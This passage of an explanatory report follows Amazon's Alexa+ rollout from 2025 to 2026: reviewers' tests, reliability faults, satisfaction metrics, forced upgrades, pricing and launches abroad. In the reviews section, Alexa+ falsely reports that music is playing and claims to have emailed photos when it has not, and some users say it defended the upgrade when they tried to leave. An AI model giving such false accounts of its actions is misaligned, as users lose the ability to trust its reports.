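Amazon's results releases for the second, third and fourth quarters of 2025 do not explain the faster pace. Reports in the spring had described problems with speed, accuracy and running costs. Progress on any of these would have allowed Amazon to send more invitations, but how much each contributed can only be inferred.

Speed is a plausible candidate, because Tran's team had found several ways to shorten the delay by the time he described them in December. Some, such as reusing the model's computation for the fixed part of a prompt, would also have made each request cheaper.

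Amazon also needed far more computing capacity, since 200 times as many customers would make 200 times as many requests if they used Alexa+ equally often. In July Jassy said that demand for the cloud division's generative AI services exceeded what it could supply. Alexa+ depends on that division's Bedrock service, so free requests from Echo owners may have competed for chips with requests from paying cloud customers.

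By the end of October the company had added more than 3.8 gigawatts of data-centre power in twelve months and expected to add at least one more by the end of the year. Amazon's own Trainium chips were handling most of the text that Bedrock processed. He presented this as good news for cloud customers and did not link it to the Alexa+ invitations.

Some of the growth came from looser eligibility rules, which required no technical progress. Amazon dropped the Echo Show requirement, then began admitting everyone who bought a new Echo. Its totals don't separate customers who waited for an invitation from those who got access by buying a device.

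## What early users and reviewers found

Alexa+ passed a million users in June 2025, before any formal reviews had appeared. The first long tests came out over the following weeks, as journalists received invitations or bought an Echo Show to get access. Ulanoff kept a diary for TechRadar's *I've spent a week with Alexa+ early access*. Tuohy described her first day in The Verge's *24 hours with Alexa Plus* and followed up in September with *Alexa Plus is smarter*. Engadget's *Alexa+ preview* and Del Rey's July article for Fortune each drew on weeks of use. Kevin Roose's New York Times review also ran in The Star as *Alexa got an AI brain transplant. How smart is it now?* (2025). Daniel Wroclawski tried the assistant with his family for Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon’s Assistant Desperately Needed* (2025).

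| Tester | Date | Device | Length of use | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulanoff | June 2025 | 15-inch Echo Show | One week | Recipes, appointments, cameras, lights |
| Tuohy | July 2025 | Several Echo Shows | 24 hours | Cooking, coffee, trip planning, a routine |
| Del Rey | July 2025 | 8-inch Echo Show | A few weeks | Music, a ride, a restaurant, tickets |
| Engadget | Mid-2025 | Echo Show 15 and iPhone app | Weeks | Rides, timers, emails, images |
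| Roose | August 2025 | Echo Show 8 | Not given | Timers, alarms, a document, shopping |
| Tuohy | September 2025 | Mainly an Echo Show 21 | A few months | Smart-home control, weather, music |
| Wroclawski | From October 2025 | First-generation Echo Show 15 | About two months | Smart home, calendar, bookings, children's questions |

The reviewers all chose their own tasks, and none counted how often Alexa+ succeeded, so their articles are good evidence that a fault existed but not of how common it was.

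In the summer of 2026, after early access had ended, David Pogue tried 135 tasks on an Echo Show 11 and got the right result about half the time, as he reported in *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*. Many of the tasks came from Amazon's list of suggestions, but he also included a trick question, and a badly linked Spotify account spoiled his first music requests. He didn't give the same tasks to the original Alexa, so his figure doesn't show whether the new assistant was better or worse. His test is more useful for showing which of the 2025 faults remained a year later.

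### Conversation

The testers agreed that Alexa+ was better to talk to than the old Alexa. Tuohy could pause, cough or change her request halfway through a sentence. The old assistant had regularly failed when Wroclawski's five-year-old son said "um" or repeated words, but Alexa+ gave him detailed answers with pictures and videos. Del Rey found the conversation mostly fluent but no better than the voice modes of ChatGPT and Perplexity, and Roose thought it was worse than ChatGPT's.

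Alexa+ was not as good at judging when somebody had finished speaking. Del Rey sometimes had to say "Alexa" again after what he considered a normal pause. Ulanoff needed at least four attempts to give it his frequent-flyer number because it kept interrupting him, and its replies sometimes stopped mid-sentence.

Alexa+ talked too much. When Engadget's reviewer asked about a ride, it read out the full address, including the unit number and zip code. The reviewer asked it to be less verbose and it agreed, but it kept wishing the reviewer a good day after every weather forecast.

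Del Rey asked Alexa+ to speak more slowly so that he could take notes, then spent several minutes getting it back to a normal speed because every correction overshot. On another occasion it told him, in effect, that a problem was his and not its own. Panay seemed intrigued when he heard about this and said Amazon was "testing a few of the boundaries" of how much personality people want.

Some of these problems outlasted early access. When Pogue tried to order a Thai meal through Grubhub, he had to tell Alexa+ four times whether he preferred Grubhub or Uber Eats.

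### Timers, alarms and music

Roose set kitchen timers for 15, 25 and 45 minutes with one sentence. Engadget's reviewer asked Alexa+, Siri and Google Assistant for a 30-minute timer and then changed it to 25 minutes. Only Alexa+ subtracted the time that had already passed, setting the new timer to about 24 and a half minutes.

When Roose told Alexa+ to cancel an alarm one morning, it ignored him. He had made the same request to the original Alexa hundreds of times without trouble.

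Del Rey had a more confusing problem with Spotify. Unless he named the Echo in front of him, Alexa+ told him that music was playing when it wasn't. He checked whether an old speaker downstairs was playing it instead, but that was silent too. An Amazon spokesperson suggested changing the default device in the Alexa app, and he gave up after trying for about ten minutes. He acknowledged that he might have overlooked a setting.

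Pogue had a similar problem a year later. He asked for Dave Brubeck's "Take Five" and got two other jazz recordings, then 23 seconds of silence, after which Alexa+ told him the song should be playing. The system had listed his paid Spotify account as a free one, which can't play songs on request. Reconnecting the account solved the problem. The cause may have been different in Del Rey's case, but both times Alexa+ gave a false report when it could have said what was wrong.

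Of these testers, only Tuohy gave figures for the delays. In September she waited more than ten seconds for the weather or a song, and up to 15 seconds for some requests. Lights and thermostats responded fast enough. She assumed this was because they used Matter, a standard that lets devices communicate directly within the home. Ulanoff had noticed long waits in June, before film recommendations and a baseball summary.

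These times are much longer than Rupanagudi's target, which was for Alexa+ to acknowledge even a complicated request within a couple of seconds. They are much shorter than in one early internal demonstration, when a song took more than 30 seconds to start, as Rausch told Roose. Wroclawski, who used a four-year-old display from October onwards, didn't complain of slow answers. Amazon's work on speed may be the reason, but there are no timings to confirm it.

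### Smart-home control

The biggest improvements and some of the most irritating failures were in smart-home control. Tuohy could ask Alexa+ in a single request to dim the lights, lower the thermostat, lock the front door, turn off the lights upstairs and remind her about the rubbish. Wroclawski could say "turn on the light over the sink" instead of the lamp's exact name. When he said the bathroom was damp, Alexa+ turned on the extractor fan.

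Setting up routines by voice worked for every tester who described trying it. Ulanoff had a garden light that dimmed to 5% and turned amber every day, and he couldn't fix it in either of two apps. Alexa+ talked him through a routine that set it back to full brightness, and after that the light worked properly. Tuohy asked for an evening routine that would run at six o'clock and on request. A routine can have only one trigger, so Alexa+ made two routines, tested the result and ran it on schedule.

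Her older routines worked less well. On her first morning she asked for a coffee, which normally started her Bosch machine, and Alexa+ replied that it couldn't make coffee. The routine ran when she asked for it by name. The next day Alexa+ told her it couldn't run routines on demand. She was still having trouble with the machine in September.

By then Tuohy also had a problem with her bathroom fan. The original Alexa would run it for 15 minutes when she asked. Alexa+ either created a routine and didn't run it, or turned the fan on and never turned it off. She tried a dozen times without getting a consistent response. She suspected that the language model sometimes passed a faulty instruction to the software that controls the devices, which fits how Alexa+ handles requests.

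At least one fault disappeared during early access. For weeks, Alexa+ didn't recognise Wroclawski's motorised kitchen curtain, and then it could suddenly open and close it. Siri had controlled the curtain throughout. In 2026, Alexa+ could tell Pogue the temperature of a room from his thermostats but couldn't change it.

After several months, Tuohy had not seen Alexa+ unlock a door or turn up the heating unprompted, the kind of failure people might fear most. Its mistakes were mostly failures to act, which are annoying with a coffee machine but, with a lock, much safer than acting unprompted.

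### Rides, restaurants and tickets

| Task | During early access | Pogue, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Worked for Del Rey; wrong pickup point for Engadget; both addresses wrong for Wroclawski | Worked |
| Restaurant table | Worked for Roose and Wroclawski; failed for Del Rey | No result described |
| Takeaway through Grubhub | Not yet available | Possible, after the repeated question |
| Home repair | No completed booking described | Septic repair unsupported; plumbing request went wrong |

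Del Rey's Uber order went smoothly once he had linked his account. Engadget's reviewer booked a car entirely by voice, but Alexa+ had chosen the wrong pickup point and the driver cancelled. In Wroclawski's booking, it got both his home address and his destination wrong, although it gave the correct home address when he then asked for it.

Del Rey's restaurant booking failed for a different reason. He wanted a table at a new sushi restaurant that didn't use OpenTable, the only reservation service Alexa+ worked with at the time, so Alexa+ offered him the restaurant's phone number. Amazon needed an agreement with another booking service, and better language models would not have helped. Alexa+ found and booked a local Italian restaurant for Wroclawski without trouble.

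Even when Alexa+ completed an errand, it didn't always save effort. Del Rey spent four minutes talking to it to find the cheapest football tickets at a nearby stadium, and wondered whether using his phone would have been quicker. Engadget's reviewer checked the price of the same Uber ride most mornings for weeks, but Alexa+ kept asking for the pickup point and destination.

None of the early testers described completing a repair booking through Thumbtack, the most ambitious task in Amazon's New York presentation. Pogue got as far as being asked when he needed a plumber, and the screen showed four possible answers, including "ASAP". When he said "ASAP" aloud, Alexa+ replied, "I'm Alexa, not Shaq," apparently having misheard him.

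### Calendars, documents and memory

Calendar management became one of the more dependable features for people who could connect their calendars. In the summer neither Ulanoff nor Del Rey could link a work account. Ulanoff dictated his appointments instead, and Alexa+ double-booked him without flagging the conflict. In the autumn Wroclawski asked for an event on the first and third Tuesday of every month, and it appeared correctly in his Google calendar. Pogue, who was scathing about almost everything else, called the calendar functions "rock-solid".

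Alexa+ handled documents less reliably. Roose emailed it a research paper so that he could hear a summary while washing the dishes, but it reported that it couldn't find the document. Wroclawski couldn't use the upload feature at first. Once it worked, he uploaded a photo of his mother's apple pie recipe, and Alexa+ recalled the exact ingredients and quantities. Two weeks later it failed to recall the recipe at first, but found it after more prompting.

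Tuohy had a similar experience in a single evening. Alexa+ answered her questions about a salmon taco recipe as she moved around the kitchen, which she considered a vast improvement over the old assistant. Then it lost the recipe and said they had not discussed salmon tacos that day.

Alexa+ also had limits on what it could email, and it did not always mention them. It emailed lists and a project timeline to Engadget's reviewer without difficulty. But after promising to send some photos it had taken through the Echo Show's camera, it said it had emailed descriptions of them instead. A note at the bottom of the email said it couldn't include the photos. The descriptions mentioned a ceiling fan that the reviewer didn't own.

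### Factual answers

Alexa+ could often answer questions about recent events. It described the Trump family's T1 phone to Ulanoff within hours of the announcement, and it gave Tuohy the set score of a Wimbledon semi-final that was still in progress. Wroclawski rated its general knowledge equal to that of ChatGPT and Gemini.

Alexa+'s errors were hard to spot because it stated them confidently. It told Wroclawski the wrong day for a snowstorm. It quoted Tuohy a price that came to $84 for a two-day ticket to the Dollywood theme park, when the park's website charged $122. She noted that Amazon listed accurate real-time information as a "known limitation". Roose asked for the best box grater according to Wirecutter, the New York Times' product-review site. Alexa+ named an OXO model, but Wirecutter's pick was a Cuisipro, and Roose noticed the mistake before ordering.

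That last mistake could have cost him money, because the assistant was about to buy the wrong grater, whereas a chatbot would only have recommended it.

Accuracy was still a problem after early access. Alexa+ told Pogue that a laptop cost $639 while the Amazon page on its screen showed $696, and it directed him to buttons that didn't exist in its app. In a European test, Alexa+ gave Notebookcheck a good vegetarian moussaka recipe but read the dashes in the ingredients list as minus signs, calling for "minus 500 grams of potatoes". The reviewer worried more about the wrong answers that sounded right. These examples don't establish an error rate, but they show that Alexa+ had not reached Prasad's "close to zero" on hallucinations.

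### Amazon's evidence of satisfaction

In July Panay told Del Rey that feedback was "overwhelmingly positive", especially about the conversation, and that early users also liked the tools for managing a household. He didn't say how Amazon had gathered or measured this feedback. A month earlier, Ulanoff had described the response on Reddit as somewhat mixed, though people who post there about a product aren't a fair sample either. A new satisfaction score, on the scale Amazon had used with its testers in 2024, would have been far more informative than Panay's summary.

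Amazon preferred to publish usage figures. In February 2026 it announced that customers were interacting with Alexa+ "more than twice as much overall", but did not explain how it had measured this. Like the October comparisons, the figure may partly reflect that early users were already keen.

Heavier use can also be a sign of failure. Tuohy's fan used to need one request, but a dozen attempts to make it work would count as twelve interactions, the same as a dozen successful requests. The Engadget reviewer's daily Uber enquiry took several turns when one should have been enough. Amazon's January post about Alexa.com refers to "twice the conversations", which may avoid counting every turn, but the post doesn't define a conversation.

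The doubling is still some evidence that Alexa+ was handling some requests successfully, since people whose requests always failed would eventually stop making them. Amazon also told Modern Retail (2026) in March that use was growing every week, when novelty would normally have worn off. If that growth was per customer, curiosity alone is a poor explanation for it.

In January Tom's Guide reported that customers interacted with their smart-home devices over 50% more than before, but this figure is harder to interpret. Repeated attempts would raise it, but one sentence can now replace three or four old commands, which would lower it. Rausch also said that customers now created most routines by voice, which is plausible given the testers' success with that feature.

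In October, Amazon reported a fourfold rise in shopping, but in the January post it reported "three times the purchases". The wording differs, so these may be separate measures. If the figure did fall, one possible explanation is that keener customers joined first. More buying also doesn't necessarily mean more satisfaction. According to Futurism, the journalist Casey Newton complained that his Echo Show 5 "constantly invites you to spend money with Amazon".

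Rausch told GeekWire (2026) that 76% of what customers did with Alexa+ was "not possible with any other AI", giving examples such as controlling devices and managing family logistics. Some of that was possible elsewhere, since Siri had been opening Wroclawski's curtain while Alexa+ couldn't find it. The percentage makes more sense as a comparison with chatbots that aren't connected to the home.

A comparison of how often Alexa+ and the original Alexa completed the same requests correctly would be more useful, but Amazon did not publish either rate.

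### Going back to the original Alexa

Roose owns five Alexa speakers and uses them mostly for music, timers and the weather. He found Alexa+ more fun to talk to but noticeably worse at some basic tasks and too unreliable to recommend, and he went back to the original Alexa. Rausch had told him that Amazon had "some edges to sand" and that many of the flaws would soon be gone. Roose expected that too, but decided to leave the testing to others.

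Wroclawski reached the opposite decision. He had been moving his smart home away from Alexa for about two years, but he paused because of Alexa+. He has more than 70 connected devices, so he had much more to gain from loosely worded commands and spoken routines. This probably explains much of the disagreement between the two reviews.

Siegler, in *Grading Alexa+ on a Curve*, had read about a dozen reviews by September and thought most of them called Alexa+ an upgrade while describing a downgrade. He suggested that Amazon should have released the new assistant under another name and left timers and routines to the old one until the new one was ready. Rausch's answer, in a January interview with Tom's Guide, was that customers can't keep track of which wake word gives them which abilities. Separate names could confuse customers, but they would have let people like Roose have both better conversation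 and a dependable alarm.

Other users had more specific reasons to leave. By the end of December, Amazon had begun upgrading some customers automatically, and PiunikaWeb (2025) was reporting complaints that Alexa+ couldn't read Kindle books aloud, which some people relied on for accessibility. Users also complained that skills had stopped working and previously reliable routines needed fixing.

Customers could return to the original Alexa by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa+" once on each device. According to TechRepublic's *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning*, some Reddit users said the command didn't work even after several attempts, and a handful said Alexa+ responded by defending the upgrade. Amazon's help page *Cancel Your Alexa+ Subscription* gives the command as "End Alexa+". According to the same page, the device returns to the original Alexa with Follow-Up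 Mode on, a setting that lets people make another request without repeating the wake word. Anyone who had kept that setting off had to turn it off again.

Amazon did not say how many customers went back to the original Alexa. Its averages for Alexa+ presumably excluded them, which would have raised the averages if those customers had used Alexa+ less than others did.

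## The end of the waitlist, January and February 2026

Amazon ended the waitlist in stages. On 5 January 2026, it opened a browser version of Alexa+ to everyone in early access. Around the same time, it was switching some Prime members' devices to the new assistant without asking them. On 4 February, it announced that anyone in the United States could use Alexa+, and it began charging customers without Prime for the full version.

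### Alexa.com

Amazon had last promised the website for the summer of 2025 but launched it on 5 January 2026, more than three months late. Android Authority's *Amazon launches Alexa Plus website to bring the assistant to your browser* (2026) reported the launch the same day. Amazon said it was rolling the site out to "all" early-access customers, so some may have had it sooner.

Alexa.com looks much like ChatGPT, with a chat window and a sidebar that lists recent conversations and links to the customer's calendar, shopping lists, uploaded files and smart-home controls. Someone at work can check who is at the front door and unlock it for a relative. A customer can paste in a recipe link, have Alexa+ adapt the recipe to the family's diets and send the ingredients to a shopping list, then follow the steps on the Echo Show in the kitchen. Alexa+ can also plan a week of meals and put the groceries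 in a basket at Amazon Fresh or Whole Foods.

Digital Citizen's *Amazon Launches Alexa.com, Bringing its AI Assistant to Desktop Browsers* reports that the site at first accepted only typed requests, and that some media and smart-home features worked differently from those on an Echo. Typing avoids several faults that testers had complained about, though it doesn't make the answers more accurate. Alexa+ can't mishear or interrupt a typed request, and a delay of a few seconds is easier to tolerate on a screen than when waiting for a light to turn on.

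Reports conflicted on who could sign in to Alexa.com. Harding (2026), in *Amazon Alexa+ released to the general public via an early access website*, wrote that anyone could now try Alexa+ there without a supported device. Notebookcheck's *Amazon brings Alexa+ to the web with Alexa.com* listed three conditions: an American Amazon account, access to Alexa+ and at least one compatible device. If Harding was right, the waitlist had practically ended a month before Amazon said so. Amazon's instructions were for "customers with Early Access", which supports Notebookcheck on the need for an invitation but doesn't settle whether users also needed a device.

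Amazon also released a redesigned Alexa phone app that put the assistant at the centre, and timed both launches to CES, GeekWire reported.

### Automatic upgrades for Prime members

For most of early access, a customer had to accept an invitation before Alexa+ replaced the original Alexa. Amazon then dropped that step for some Prime members. Technology sites reported the change around 12 January, when Android Authority's *Amazon is forcibly upgrading Prime members to Alexa Plus* (2026) relayed complaints that The Verge had found on Reddit. The upgrades had begun by the end of December, when users were already complaining. In January, TechRepublic described Alexa+ having trouble playing Christmas songs, among other problems.

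Amazon told customers about the upgrade through a message in the app, which Stuff's *Amazon’s Alexa+ will run on almost all devices* reproduced from VICE. Amazon wrote that Prime members got Alexa+ for free and that it would update the devices on their account. The upgrade would take a few minutes and require no action, and Amazon would send a confirmation email afterward. The message also gave the command for switching back to the original Alexa. Customers could not decline the upgrade in advance, so anyone who preferred the original could only switch back afterward.

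Many users said on Reddit that they noticed Alexa+ only when Alexa's voice or behaviour changed. The message was in the future tense, so Amazon apparently meant to notify at least some of them in advance. But people who only talk to their Echo have little reason to open the app and could easily have missed the message.

The strongest objections were to being upgraded without consent. TechRadar's *Amazon is pushing Alexa+ upgrades on Prime members* quotes one Reddit user who wrote, "It's all the non-consent that’s bothering me right now," and another who did not want "an assistant with attitude". Others disliked the new voices, the slower replies and the advertising. One person who went back to the original Alexa reported so many adverts that they returned to Alexa+, and another claimed that setting the language to Canadian English stopped the adverts. These individual anecdotes don't show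 that Amazon was punishing people for leaving.

The complaint about Kindle books is easier to verify. Amazon's help page *Alexa Doesn't Read My Kindle Books* confirms that Kindle Assistive Reader is not available on Alexa+, so the automatic upgrade took it away from people who needed it.

TechRepublic pointed out that other companies also turn on AI features by default, including Google with its AI search summaries. Those summaries are easier to ignore because people can scroll past them. An Echo runs one assistant at a time, so everyone in the house has to use the same one.

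Amazon didn't explain the timing. One likely reason is that every Prime member was about to become entitled to Alexa+, and upgrading them in batches would spread the load. Amazon had also learned less about how Alexa+ would suit people who hadn't asked for it, since the people on the waitlist had.

Rausch told Perez (2026), in *Alexa+, Amazon’s AI assistant, is now available to everyone in the U.S*, that the percentage of customers who went back to the original Alexa was in the low single digits. One to three per cent of 20 million customers would be 200,000 to 600,000 people. This is good news for Amazon, but the figure probably understates the dissatisfaction. People tend to keep whatever a company has set up for them, some customers wouldn't have known that they could go back, others had tried and failed, and many of those upgraded automatically had only a few weeks to decide.

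### The announcement of 4 February

Amazon announced the end of the waitlist 310 days after the first invitations. Prime members no longer needed an invitation or a new Echo to get Alexa+. They could say "Alexa, upgrade to Alexa+" or sign in at Alexa.com.

Rausch told Perez that Amazon had "tens of millions of customers using Alexa+ now". This was a stronger claim than the one in the written announcement, which used the word "joined" rather than "using".

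Rausch also described changes Amazon had made in response to complaints. Some customers had disliked the new voice, so during setup Alexa+ now demonstrated an updated version of its old voice and explained how to switch. When it wasn't sure whether somebody was talking to it, it would ask "Is that for me?" instead of joining in. When asked whether customers could choose a personality, he said only "Stay tuned". By July 2026 Amazon offered four styles, called Brief, Chill, Sweet and Sassy. Brief was a response to the many people who had found Alexa+ too talkative, but it was introduced after early access had ended.

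Rausch gave no figures for how many people used Alexa+ to book or order things through other companies, though after ten months Amazon must have known how often customers tried. The announcement also included no measure of accuracy or speed.

### Three ways to use it

From 4 February, customers in the United States could choose from three plans. Android Authority's *Amazon users now have three ways to access Alexa Plus* described the same three that day. Amazon reworded its own explanation of the plans in September 2026.

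| Plan | Cost | Where it works | Limit on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa+ with Prime | Nothing beyond the Prime fee | Alexa devices, Alexa.com and the app, for the whole household | None |
| Alexa+ chat | Free | Alexa.com and the app, by text | Yes, but undisclosed |
| Alexa+ subscription | $19.99 a month | Same as with Prime | None |

A year of the Alexa+ subscription costs $239.88. Prime, which includes Alexa+ as well as free delivery, films and music, costs $139 a year, or $100.88 less. Seven months of the subscription cost $139.93, slightly more than a full year of Prime. Prime costs $14.99 a month when paid monthly, or $179.88 over a year, which is $60 less than the subscription. Even someone who wants Alexa+ for only one month would save $5 by joining Prime.

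The subscription is never cheaper than Prime, however long a customer keeps it. AppleInsider found the price odd, and heise online called the subscription a very bad deal. Some customers might still subscribe because they object to Prime or haven't compared the prices, but Amazon is unlikely to have expected many of them.

The price makes more sense as an advertisement for Prime. Amazon can present Alexa+ as a benefit worth $240 a year that members get at no extra charge. Rausch told Perez that unlimited use was "basically a paid tier level of access that we're including in Prime now". Harding had already concluded in January that Amazon wanted Alexa+ to push people towards Prime, and noted that Amazon could also make money through the assistant's links to its shops. Perez's comparison with the price of ChatGPT Plus, OpenAI's paid plan, makes the $19.99 look normal, but ChatGPT Plus isn't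 included in a cheaper membership as Alexa+ is.

TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Alexa+ AI Assistant to All US Users After Yearlong Rollout* (2026) described the charge as a shift away from treating Alexa as a loss leader, a product sold at a loss to encourage other purchases. This is true for customers without Prime. For members, Amazon still has to recover the cost elsewhere, and it can now hope they will keep paying for Prime as well as shop by voice. If they cancel, their devices go back to the original Alexa at the end of the membership period, according to Amazon's help page on cancelling, so a family used to the new assistant would lose it along with free delivery.

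The free chat is harder to assess because Amazon wouldn't say how much people could use it. Rausch called the limits "great" and "generous", and the company told Perez that they were mainly there to prevent abuse. Automated abuse is a reasonable concern for any free chatbot, but it doesn't explain why the free version can't be used on an Echo, which would be an awkward device for sending thousands of requests. TechRepublic thought Amazon wanted to let people try Alexa+ and encourage heavier users to pay or join Prime, which explains the restriction better.

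It is also unclear how much the free chat can do. Amazon recommends it for quick answers, planning and research, and promises the "full" set of capabilities only to Prime members and subscribers, but later says that Alexa+ can book reservations and coordinate family calendars "no matter how" customers use it. People can't turn off the free chat, even if they have deactivated everything else.

### What early-access users without Prime lost

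During early access, customers without Prime could use Alexa+ by voice on an Echo for free, including to control the lights and call a car. After 4 February, they had to join Prime or subscribe to keep doing so. Otherwise, their Echo would return to the original Alexa, and they could use Alexa+ only through the limited text chat on a phone or computer.

Amazon mentioned no grace period for these customers in its announcement. It had been open about the price since the New York event. The free period lasted until the end of January, as Amazon had told Consumer Reports it would, but only four days longer. Someone without Prime who bought an Echo Dot Max when it went on sale at the end of October had about three months of Alexa+ before having to pay. People who bought an Echo Show in the spring of 2025 had up to ten months, depending on when Amazon gave them access.

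Those who owned a Fire TV got part of it back on 19 August 2026, when Amazon made Alexa+ free on Fire TV devices in the United States (Moon, 2026, *Amazon's Alexa+ AI assistant is now free for anyone*). Amazon again upgraded customers automatically, this time whether or not they had Prime. Customers can search for films in their own words, ask general questions and control lights and locks through the television. They still need Prime or the subscription for routines, some Ring camera features and Alexa+ on an Echo.

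The rest of the pricing was still in place late in the year. Amazon's *Introducing Alexa+, the next generation of Alexa*, which already includes the October 2026 release in Japan, lists the assistant as included with Prime at no additional cost and free on compatible Fire TVs.

### What "everyone" covered

"All U.S. customers" meant people with a personal Amazon account. Amazon's *Alexa+ Requirements* excludes business accounts, so to use Alexa+ on an office Echo, a company would have to reset the device and register it to someone's personal account. The device must also be set to a supported language.

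Amazon's compatibility page still excludes the oldest Echo models, Fire TVs running Fire OS 5, the Fire 7 tablet, and tablets running Fire OS 5, 6 or 7. The February 2025 list of excluded devices, reported in The Shortcut's *Alexa+ won’t work on these Amazon Echo devices*, also had the first-generation Echo Plus, which Amazon's page no longer excludes. Amazon may have found that this speaker could run Alexa+, or one of the lists may be wrong, so an owner had good reason to check before paying for a subscription.

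In early 2026 BGR's *Every Amazon Echo Speaker Compatible With Alexa+* reported that the Echo Hub, Studio, Auto and Buds weren't supported yet but might be later. Tom's Guide, however, had counted the Hub as compatible the previous autumn. BGR presumably meant the older Studio, since Amazon was selling a new one built for Alexa+.

If Rausch's figure of 97% applies to the 600 million Alexa devices sold, 18 million can't run Alexa+, though many of those are no doubt out of use. Amazon's 2024 expectation that 3.8 million people would have no suitable device is a better guide to how many were left out, although some will have bought a newer one since. People without a suitable device could still use Alexa.com and the app.

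### Features that had arrived and features that hadn't

In June 2025 Sveum named eight features that customers were still waiting for. Amazon had delivered at least three by the time early access ended. The browser version had opened, customers could fill a grocery basket by asking for a week of meals, and Perez listed the music generator Suno among the services that worked with Alexa+. Amazon also said in February that customers could order takeaways, though it didn't name Grubhub.

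In July 2026, Amazon updated the post in which it first presented Alexa+ (Amazon, 2025). The updated post included three more features, bringing the total to six of the eight: Grubhub, finding a particular scene in a film on Fire TV, and appointments through Vagaro, the booking service for salons and spas. Its descriptions of gift ideas and of personalised reminders for each family member are too vague to show whether those two features had arrived in the form Amazon originally promised.

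Concert tickets were a clearer disappointment. In New York, Amazon had played a film in which Alexa+ booked them. According to the July 2026 version of the post, Alexa+ can remind customers when tickets go on sale on Ticketmaster. Customers still have to get through the queue and pay.

Amazon's most ambitious promise was that Alexa+ would navigate a website and arrange an oven repair without supervision. In February 2026 Amazon said that customers could schedule home repairs, and Perez listed Thumbtack among the working services. Yet in the July post Amazon still used the future tense, writing that agentic capabilities "will enable" Alexa+ to navigate the internet by itself and that Alexa+ "will be able to" use Thumbtack to arrange the repair.

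Amazon may have left those sentences unchanged since 2025, but it had updated much of the text around them, and companies usually announce when their most impressive feature is ready. Or customers may have been able to request a repair through a prebuilt connection to Thumbtack while the general ability to operate websites was still unfinished. That would fit both the February announcement and Pogue's failed request for a plumber in the summer.

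### Early access in other countries

Amazon used the same method abroad, offering Alexa+ free during early access and then charging customers without Prime. It opened Alexa+ to everyone in Canada on 11 June 2026, at 27.99 Canadian dollars a month or nothing extra with Prime, and kept the free text chat. According to TechRadar, Alexa+ reached Britain in March and was also released in Australia. By 21 July Amazon had early-access programmes in Britain, Germany, Austria, France, Italy, Spain, Brazil and Mexico, and only the United States and Canada were fully open. India followed in September, according to GadgetBond's *Amazon launches Alexa+ in India* (2026). Japan followed on 29 October, with a planned price of 3,000 yen a month after early access, according to the Japanese news site ケータイ Watch (2026). The browser version again came later than the voice assistant. British customers got Alexa.com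 in July, about four months after Alexa+ itself, according to Wilmot's *Alexa.com is officially live in the UK* (2026). Italian customers got it on 10 November, while their country was still in early access, according to Williams's *Alexa+ arrives on the web* (2026).
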